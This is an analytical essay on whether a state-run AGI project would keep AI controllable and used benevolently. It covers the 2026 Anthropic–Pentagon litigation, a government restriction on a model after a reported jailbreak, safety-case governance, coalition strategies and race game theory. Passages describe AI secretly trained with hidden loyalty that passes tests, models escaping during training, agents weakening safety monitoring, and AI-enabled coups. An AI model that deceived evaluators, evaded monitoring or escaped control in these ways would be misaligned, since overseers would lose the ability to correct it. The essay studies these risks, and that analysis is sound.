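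Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

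Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning his under secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here."

Michael had set out the government's case in a four-page memorandum, arguing that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war and leave the Pentagon with a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei, however, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object. Lawfare describes a related worry that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails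 into its products.

The Pentagon's position does not depend on Anthropic being hostile. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of a vital system creates uncertainty for military operations. Commanders who rely on Claude need to know beforehand that it will work. Unlike Amodei, they answer to elected officials.

### The August and September rulings

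On 27 August, Judge Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The designation before her rested on a law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She found no reason to believe Anthropic would do so. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, without first giving the company a chance to respond.

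By then the government had abandoned its main technical argument. Nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The company also could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing its two limits. An installed model does not change, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

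Hegseth had made another designation under a 2018 procurement law, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review it. A three-judge panel upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that good intentions make no difference. Anthropic's lack of a remote kill switch did not help its case, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Katsas had raised this point at the hearing in May, saying that AI would be "totally different" three months later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

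The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The Pentagon had given Anthropic a share of a $200 million contract even though the company had argued publicly for AI safety for years. Officials acted against the company only after it refused the clause they considered essential.

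Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive and deceptive acts, as it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that, on the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being treated as a national security threat itself. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

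The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because they apply different laws. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But Lin saw the Pentagon's actions as punishment for criticism, while Katsas saw them as the result of a failed contract negotiation.

The designation under the 2018 law is still in force, but the one that Lin set aside is not. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal Lin's decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,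 thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### What the Pentagon controlled

| Kind of control | Who had it while the Pentagon used Claude |
|---|---|
| Legal authority | The Pentagon over its own users, Anthropic over the people who trained Claude |
| Custody | The Pentagon and its contractors for installed models, Anthropic for models in development |
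| Technical control | Anthropic in part, through training, and nobody completely |

The Pentagon called the Claude models it used a black box even though it had custody of them. It could replace Anthropic with a company that accepted its terms, but the government has acknowledged that other companies' models are just as opaque. The Pentagon's victory in September confirmed its legal authority to choose suppliers but did not improve its technical control of the models.

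Katsas's reasoning gives supporters of a national project a good argument. If the people who train each new version shape its behaviour, a state that holds a finished model is independent of the company only until it needs the next one. If a national project employed those people, the state would no longer depend on the company's goodwill.

A national project would still depend on its developers' methods, which can go wrong without any ill will. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version instead of the one for government. Anthropic worked with the agency to correct this. A state laboratory could just as easily train a model whose safeguards did not suit all its users, and more dangerous faults might be much harder to notice.

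Hegseth's response to Amodei's warning about autonomous weapons is a bad sign for a national project. The Pentagon could test Claude's reliability itself, and armed forces have their own reasons to avoid weapons that fail. But Hegseth threatened Anthropic for raising doubts about its own product. A national project's safety would depend on engineers reporting similar doubts, and they would be government employees or contractors with much less power to refuse than Anthropic had.

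### Early access and the restriction on Fable 5

The events of June 2026 concerned who decides whether a company may release a model. In late May the Trump administration held back an executive order on the most capable ("frontier") models, then issued a slightly modified version in June. According to The Cairo Review, the order creates a voluntary 30-day process in which companies give the government access to a model before release for classified testing. Companies do not need a licence or permission to release the model. Several AI executives reportedly believe that the government expects early access and continuous consultation anyway.

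The dispute over Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, went further. Mythos 5 is one of a line of models so good at hacking that Anthropic at first gave only selected organizations access. The government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5 because it believed someone had found a way to jailbreak it, or get round its safeguards, but gave no evidence or details. The cloud provider Amazon Web Services had reportedly alerted officials to the problem. Anthropic considered the problem too limited to justify broad restrictions.

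The Cairo Review concludes that cloud companies, AI laboratories, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised the decision together, and that it is still unclear who has the authority to delay or restrict a model. The government could act quickly against a release that Anthropic had judged safe, which is the kind of power supporters of state control want. But if the reports are right, officials learned of the problem from a company. Officials published no evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the restriction was wise or whether anyone in government had the expertise to judge.

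Such interventions can also push users towards systems the government does not control. If foreign customers fear that Washington may suddenly cut off an American model, open Chinese models become more attractive.

Controlling releases may also come too late to prevent loss of control. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a powerful model could escape during training or while its developers use it internally. OpenAI's agents have already weakened the company's safety monitoring. A national project would have authority over a model from the start of training, which is an advantage over letting the government see it 30 days before release.

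### What a careful state project would contain

A single chain of command could also avoid the confusion over Fable 5, because everyone would know who could stop a model. A state project would not need to release a model early to keep customers. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor got ahead. A single project would have no domestic competitor, as Aschenbrenner also argues, so it could keep to one list of danger thresholds.

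She takes no position on whether the government should start such a project. Her design for one aims to use legal authority and custody to create opportunities to notice technical failures.

- **Pauses:** Any member of the technical staff could have a training run halted through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model and so could not fall under its influence. Staff might have to justify the halt within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt.
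- **Checkpoints:** The technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough, before and after the main training, before internal use, and before giving the model new access. The board could let work continue only by a supermajority.
- **Reports:** The team would test for dangerous abilities at regular intervals, whenever effective computing power (adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor, and whenever a listed ability appeared.
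- **Audit:** A special inspector general with technical expertise could look for weaknesses in the project's safety work.

When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025, OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling of effective computing power, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A sixteenfold increase would trigger four tests at OpenAI, two at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind.

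The board would need more power than comparable bodies have had. During the Manhattan Project, four physicists advised the Interim Committee on atomic policy, but they were not full members and the committee did not have to follow their advice. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants, can demand access and a reply but cannot make the Department of Energy follow its recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers something closer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose decisions on reactor safety are binding.

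Finding qualified board members would be difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Most people with the expertise work for the laboratories or a few independent organizations such as METR, and the project might hire many of them.

Her most important conclusion is that a convincing safety case for a very advanced model may be impossible by the time the project can train it. A project that followed her rules would then have to stop, perhaps for a long time. She accepts this, whereas the Commission and Aschenbrenner want a project to win.

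### Secrecy and military urgency

A private company can contest government decisions in public. Anthropic's lawsuit put Michael's memorandum and many of the Pentagon's emails in the court record. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers and 149 former judges. If the same disagreement had arisen between an engineer and a general inside a classified project, the public would probably never have heard of it.

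The engineer might also have little legal protection. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the federal office that handles whistleblower complaints says nobody has tested whether existing law protects people who use official dissent channels. Contractors are protected only if they report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Congress could change the law on both points before a project began.

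Courts are also reluctant to intervene during a war. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. Judges would probably hesitate even more to halt a project that the president called essential to beating China.

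State custody would remove commercial pressure, but military urgency driven by fear of China could also weaken the project's internal checks. Hegseth excluded Anthropic before giving it a chance to respond, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that the need to move quickly justified this. It also accepted his preference for making a clean break rather than taking the time to examine each contractor's use of Claude. This reasoning may be acceptable for replacing a supplier, but in a training run it would let officials skip a checkpoint and examine the safety case afterwards, when it might be too late.

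Companies are a poor alternative if they control their systems badly, and METR's review found serious gaps in Anthropic's case that misalignment risk was low. A state project might well do better if its board's decisions were binding, its staff could dissent safely and it was willing to stop. But nothing in the government's conduct in 2026 suggests that it would build such a project, so the premise that state control keeps the system controllable remains unsupported.

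### State control for other purposes

Congress is considering ways to control AI companies without owning them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

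These proposals would settle the question of authority that the Fable 5 dispute left open. Evaluators inside the companies could also see models still in training or internal use. And because the regulator would not be building AGI, its officials would have less reason to excuse a weak safety case. The proposals' weakness is that they are slow, as Aschenbrenner says of regulation in general. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act today, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, in mid-2028, which may be too late on his forecast.

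Some supporters of public ownership, including Schneier on Security and Senator Sanders, propose it for reasons other than winning a race. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as contingency planning and adds that a takeover would raise constitutional, antitrust and compensation questions that would take a long time to resolve.

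Public ownership for purposes other than winning would not give the government technical control either. But an agency that did not have to beat China could wait until its engineers had a convincing safety case. It would also have less need to keep its research secret, so outside experts could check the work.

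## Amodei's coalition of democracies and the benevolent hegemon premise

If a state project stayed secure, aligned its system and kept command of it, its government would have more power than any before it. The benevolent hegemon premise is that the government would use this power well. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has described in some detail how a democratic winner should behave, but he wants a coalition of democracies to lead and has not proposed a state-run project.

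### The entente and an "eternal 1991"

Amodei set out his plan in an essay of October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy by itself, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance, so democracies would have to get ahead deliberately. He called this an "entente strategy", after the title of a forthcoming RAND paper, and offered it as his current guess at the best approach. It has three stages:

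1. The coalition secures its supply of chips, builds larger models quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them.
2. It uses AI to gain "robust military superiority", and offers to share AI's benefits with countries that support its efforts to promote democracy.
3. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they too are better off giving up the competition and taking the benefits.

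Amodei hoped that even a temporary lead could become durable. He called this outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal.

Amodei's plan calls for close cooperation between private companies and democratic governments. This does not require a central laboratory, so the plan does not depend on the premise about pooled effort. It still assumes that rivals will let the coalition pull ahead and that the coalition will keep its side of the bargain.

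Like Amodei, Aschenbrenner argues that the free world must prevail, and he would reach a similar end through a national project and a settlement with China. They differ on what happens inside China. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere, and the Chinese Communist Party might survive his settlement. Amodei expects democracies to use their AI to get information past the censors, and he imagines dissidents everywhere carrying an AI as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. This would threaten the party's rule. Supporters of a benevolent hegemon therefore disagree about whether benevolence means leaving a rival government alone or helping its citizens replace it.

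### How Amodei's position changed

In January 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that the incoming Trump administration had a chance to give the free world a "historic advantage" (Amodei and Pottinger 2025).

A year later Amodei was more worried that the winning democracies might themselves abuse AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) he ranked the actors he feared might use AI to seize or abuse power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of other undemocratic countries with large data centres and of AI companies like his own. He compared democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He wrote that they should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.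 That excluded mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. The next month his company's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons reached a crisis point.

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, called for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. The company now objected to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expected a continuing contest in which a large lead would give democracies time to set rules and leverage to get Beijing's cooperation on safety. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the lead keeps growing because a stronger coalition attracts more partners and talent, even though a continuing contest sounds more modest than an "eternal 1991".

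In June Amodei described the coalition in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Sovereign states would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. Countries that are not natural allies could join if they met these standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. He expected a large lead to matter enormously, and compared a country with powerful AI facing a rival three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. He also worried that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, which counts against a state monopoly as much as a private one.

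In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Anthropic gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. He also joined more than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories in asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. But he still wanted to keep chips from China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes the Chinese commerce ministry calling his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Although the ministry treated one executive's essay as American policy, its response suggests how a promise of benevolent leadership sounds to the country that would have to accept it.

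Later that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. These measures restrain companies, not the government. In November, Amodei proposed legal speed limits on self-improving AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but wrote that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. In December, he said the United States should pause only if China does too, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

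Throughout these two years Amodei wanted democracies to stay ahead. By the end he also wanted them to move more slowly and accept limits on their own use of AI. Those limits would make a benevolent winner more likely, but most are still proposals. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in September.

### Three claims and the problem of time

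The premise combines separate claims about rivals, allies and citizens, and a government could satisfy one without the others.

| Group | What good conduct would require | What has encouraged it so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | No conquest or coercion, and a share of the benefits | Fear of retaliation |
| Allies | A real say in decisions and the freedom to leave | The need for their bases, chips and markets |
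| Citizens | Elections, rights and courts that keep working | The need for soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers |

A decisive strategic advantage would weaken every incentive in the last column. A government that no longer feared retaliation or needed other people's help would have little reason to behave well unless it wanted to or its institutions still forced it to.

The longer the advantage lasts, the harder the premise is to satisfy. A five-year advantage requires one or two presidents to use it well, but a permanent one passes to every later government, so trusting the current president or the next is not enough. Suppose each presidential term carried an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious, irreversible abuse. Over a century, or 25 terms, the chance of at least one such abuse would be 1 − 0.98²⁵, about 40 per cent. The 2 per cent is invented, and good institutions might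 lower it over time.

### Why a democratic winner might behave well

American presidents face elections, a two-term limit, independent courts and a Congress that controls the budget. China has no comparable way to stop its leaders. The American checks have sometimes corrected secret abuses. The National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk for more than a decade before Edward Snowden exposed the programme in 2013. Two years later a federal appeals court found it unlawful and Congress ended it.

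Allies also have some reason to trust the United States. When France left NATO's military command in 1966 and told American forces to leave the country, they complied. The Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty on American bases in 1991, and the United States withdrew the following year. The Soviet Union, by contrast, sent tanks into Hungary and Czechoslovakia when they tried to act independently.

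The political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that a state that has just won a great war can do better by joining institutions that limit its power and give weaker states a say than by dominating them. Constant coercion drains its resources and provokes resistance. If weaker states have a say, they will cooperate willingly, and the order may outlast the leading state's period of greatest strength. Democracies can make more believable promises of restraint because foreigners can watch their debates and lobby their officials. Ikenberry's main example of success is the American-led order after 1945.

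How the United States has treated its rivals is harder to judge, but it did not attack the Soviet Union in the years when only America had atomic weapons. After 1991 it paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons, and it supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Supporters can fairly say that few dominant states have treated former or potential enemies so generously.

Ikenberry's explanation depends on the winner needing other countries to cooperate. In 1945 the United States needed European soldiers, foreign bases and trading partners to contain the Soviet Union. If superintelligence could supply armies and goods without them, the United States would save much less effort by restraining itself. The record since 1945 is therefore good evidence of how a powerful America behaves when it needs allies, but weaker evidence of how it would behave without that need.

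### Interventions and domination

Other countries experienced the same order differently, because a democracy with courts and elections at home can still overthrow a democracy abroad. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), Lindsey O'Rourke counts 64 covert and six overt American attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989. In 1954, a CIA-backed coup overthrew Guatemala's elected president.

The eternal 1991 that Amodei hopes for could permanently extend the pattern of American wars that followed the Cold War. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Nuno Monteiro found that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. He argues that without a rival of equal strength, the United States had less reason to avoid fighting weaker states, which had no protector. John Mearsheimer argues in *The Great Delusion* (2018) that a liberal power without such rivals is tempted to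 remake other countries in its own image, and he blames this ambition for several disastrous wars. The United States led the invasion of Iraq in 2003 despite objections from its allies France and Germany.

Defenders reply that some of these wars, such as the expulsion of Iraq from Kuwait, had wide international support, and that others were meant to stop mass killing. The United States also withdrew from Iraq and Afghanistan without annexing either. These are good reasons to expect a less brutal hegemon than most, but they don't show that it would leave weaker countries alone.

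*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects to Amodei's use of democracy as the test. Authoritarianism describes how a country treats its own people, so anyone worried about threats to other countries should ask whether a country is aggressive. By that standard, the American record is a problem for the premise of a benevolent hegemon. But Amodei is worried about more than conquest. He thinks AI could make repression nearly impossible to overthrow even if no state took over the world, which he considers a disaster for the people living under it.

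Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against racing to AGI, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the plan is fundamentally flawed whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, and that it is contrary to American security interests. He expects the coalition to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, in which case its leaders' good intentions would not matter.

A different objection applies even if the winner always behaves well. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. On this view, freedom requires protection against other people's unchecked power, so a world whose safety and prosperity depended on one government's goodwill would still be dominated. Someone who cares only about results may accept that in exchange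 for security. But Pettit's view explains why a foreign government might refuse even a generous and sincere offer, and why the means of holding the winner to its word matter as much as its intentions.

### Coups that need few people

Dictators have always needed soldiers to fire and officials to process orders, and these people can limit a dictator's power if enough of them refuse. Amodei thinks AI could remove this limit, since a handful of people might command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. This danger is most relevant to the claim about citizens, because it could make constitutional checks ineffective even while they remain law.

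*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways it could happen:

- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally and will follow unlawful orders.
- Someone inside a project trains an AI to serve him secretly. The AI behaves normally in tests, and if it helps to build its successors, it passes the loyalty on to them.
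- A small group has sole access to the best systems, and uses millions of copies to plan a coup, hack its opponents or design weapons that nobody else can match.

The second route could succeed even if the project aligns its AI very well. An AI that faithfully pursues its developers' goals is more dangerous if one of those developers wants to seize power. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to train AI that refuses to help with coups, let outsiders audit it for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest capabilities.

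One reply is that a coup in an established democracy is unlikely, and that soldiers, judges and civil servants would notice an attempt to replace them. They probably would notice robots taking over the army, but they might not detect an AI system's secret loyalty until the system was already in use. An emergency such as a race with China would also give a president a publicly acceptable reason to automate the armed forces quickly.

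### Whether one project is worse than several

In their essay for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson say they think centralizing Western AGI development is probably bad on balance because it would concentrate power, though they call the question very uncertain. Without competitors, fewer people outside the project would have both the skill to find a secret loyalty and a reason to expose it. The project would also have no commercial need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And it would work more closely with the president than several companies could, which would leave fewer independent centres of power.

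Hadshar and Davidson accept that careful design could reduce the concentration of power. A central project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Congress could also ban the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But they have not seen a plan they consider robust enough. A company has to sell good products to survive, while a project that shares its models only because the rules require it could stop once it was powerful enough to ignore the rules.

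Supporters of centralization sometimes argue that it will happen anyway, so people should focus on designing it well. Rising costs may reduce the number of developers, but Hadshar and Davidson point out that two can still make a profit if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to build. They also suggest ways to stop one company from getting too far ahead, such as requiring it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

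Hadshar and Davidson's verdict depends partly on how likely misaligned AI is to take over. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, lower than many people in the field do, and doubt that centralization would reduce it much. Someone who thought the danger was greater and a single project much safer could reasonably accept a higher risk of dictatorship. They list this among the ways they could be wrong, along with the possibility that regulation will fail to restrain competing companies.

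Aschenbrenner would add that company executives are a poor alternative to an elected government because nobody voted for them, and Amodei himself counts AI companies among the dangers. Having several companies might also provide less of a check than Hadshar and Davidson hope. If all of them sold the government models without limits on their use, a president could get the tools for a coup without owning a laboratory, so competition protects citizens best when some companies are able to refuse such sales.

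The case against centralization is still stronger on present evidence. Supporters of centralization have yet to explain what would stop the people in charge of a victorious project from ignoring their legal limits. Hadshar and Davidson make the more modest point that, whether or not development is centralized, running it well would be much better than running it badly.

### Ways to bind the winner

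Amodei's own answer is to put more "fingers on the button". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes that courts or a legal review panel hold an off switch for autonomous weapons, and that the weapons themselves seek out and obey legitimate oversight. A president who gave an unlawful order would then need the cooperation of people or machines bound by the law.

Dividing control among several keyholders works only if they do not owe their jobs to the president, they know what the system is doing, and nobody can run a copy without the switch. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because whoever controls the weights and enough chips could retrain the system in secret. A panel of keyholders would therefore need some control over the computers as well as the weapons. Requiring more keys would also slow the response to an attack, so a government that felt threatened would be tempted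 to keep an override.

An allied project would give other countries some control. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar use as their model the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. The American member started with 61 per cent of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of partners with at least another 12.5 per cent. The founders began with a temporary agreement, which let them start quickly and settle the hardest questions later. Under the permanent agreement of 1973, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes.

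Intelsat is a case of a leading country giving up control of a strategic technology in stages. But the United States needed its partners for the system to work, because an international satellite link is useless without a ground station at the other end. A country with superintelligence on its own soil would not need its partners in this way, and could ignore a vote it had lost. Allies would have more protection if some of the data centres stood on their territory, or if the weights could not run without a key that they held. Some allies already have similar leverage, because the supply chain for advanced chips runs through Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, but superintelligence might help the United States to build its own.

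An allied project also leaves China out. MacAskill has proposed that when AI crosses an agreed threshold, developers pause while an international convention draws up rules for what comes next. No country would have won yet, so each would still have something to bargain with. However, the leading country would have to stop just when it had the most to gain from continuing, and its rivals would have to trust that it had stopped.

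All these proposals have the same problem as Aschenbrenner's settlement, which is that nobody could force a permanent winner to keep a promise it made before victory. Writing the promise into law would help only while courts could enforce it. Training the AI to uphold the promise might work for longer, but researchers would need to verify that the system would refuse to break it and prevent anyone from secretly changing the system later. They do not yet know how to do either reliably.

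The United States could bind itself more firmly by giving others something it could not take back, such as a working veto or copies of the model. But they could then resist the United States, and its lead would no longer be a decisive strategic advantage.

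## "The Manhattan Trap" and weighing a rival's victory against loss of control

Even if nobody can make a victorious United States keep its promises, supporters of a national project can argue that a Chinese victory would be worse, but they also have to show that it would be bad enough to justify the added danger of racing. In "The Manhattan Trap", Katzke and Futerman argue that supporters underestimate this danger, because it follows from the same assumptions that make them want to race.

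### How the case for racing undermines itself

Katzke and Futerman grant the premise of decisive advantage for the sake of argument, and assume that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. A rival then has a reason to attack before the project succeeds, and they find only three things that might prevent such an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. The United States might hide its progress, but this is unlikely because the project needs enormous data centres. China might hold off because it thought it could win, but that requires a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

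A project that survives this stage will have built a system able to overpower nuclear states. Losing control of it would threaten the country that built it as much as any enemy could. Katzke and Futerman think loss of control is also more likely if the assumption of decisive advantage is true, since the very fast progress such an advantage requires would leave little time to find new methods of control.

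If the system stays under control, the few people who command it could seize power at home, and the race would have led them to build it quickly, secretly and without public debate. The project could therefore destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

A project succeeds only if it avoids war, loss of control and dictatorship. As a hypothetical example, if it had an independent 80 per cent chance of avoiding each one, it would succeed about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). At 95 per cent each, it would succeed 86 per cent of the time. Katzke and Futerman show convincingly that the dangers grow with the prize. Whether the dangers outweigh the prize depends on probabilities they do not estimate, including that of loss of control.

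### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

Supporters tend to see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, where each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, where each country prefers to race only if the other does. They illustrate this with the following payoffs.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
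| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is above about 11 per cent. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above 50 per cent. The worse a race would be for both countries, the less they need to trust each other. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work without perfect verification.

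The main objection is that a state may prefer winning to mutual restraint. A government that wanted dominance would score racing alone above 10, which would turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes something similar. It measures a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. It argues that governments see defeat as an immediate threat and misalignment as a later one. That may be true of many politicians, but the formula leaves out catastrophe, so it inevitably favours racing.

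The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model that can produce either game. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one, and exactly one of them builds AGI. The winner's payoff is A and the loser's is B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c to reflect the added risk of catastrophe.

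When its rival stays at the baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − x, and winning is worth A − B more than losing. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If c is larger, mutual restraint is also stable, and the countries face a coordination problem. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, restraint is stable when c is above 1.6. Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, because the loser can still adopt the technology. Someone who feared subjugation might set B at −10, and restraint would then be stable only if c were above 4.

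In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about a single round of the game, which he expects to end in mutual sabotage. But he too finds that adding cumulative risks such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that restraint means nobody builds superintelligence. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 0, winning is worth 1 and loss of control is worth −9. If the chance of losing control is q, racing alone is worth (1 − q) − 9q, which is negative once q is above 10 per cent. This threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, because nobody loses when both countries stop. In RAND's model somebody always wins, so each country still has to fear defeat even if both go slowly. Countries that fear each other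 may therefore find it easier to keep an agreement to stop than an agreement to slow down.

Fear of defeat still raises the amount of trust a country needs. With the same numbers and a 20 per cent chance of losing control, a country that put the harm from defeat at 1 would have to be at least 44 per cent sure that its rival had stopped. If it put the harm at 5, it would have to be at least 71 per cent sure.

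### When the rival is already racing

These results are less helpful to a country whose rival has already started. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of catastrophe then no longer deters countries from racing. A misaligned AGI would ruin both countries whoever built it, so the loss is the same whether a country races or waits, and it cancels out when the two options are compared. Tan finds a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which rational countries deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it, and this region widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Similarly, in RAND's model, once one country accelerates, both incur c anyway, so the other always does better by accelerating too.

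The risk of catastrophe cancels out only if a second racer doesn't add to it. If an American project raised the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 30 per cent, for example by making China hurry, the extra 10 points would count against joining the race. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one. Tan also assumes that the country in second place ends up with almost nothing, which is disputed.

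In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model countries that each choose between pausing and racing, where a catastrophe can be far worse than defeat. They find four possible situations.

| Situation | What the countries do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Each pauses if it trusts the other to pause |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the country behind races |
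| Preemption | Both race |

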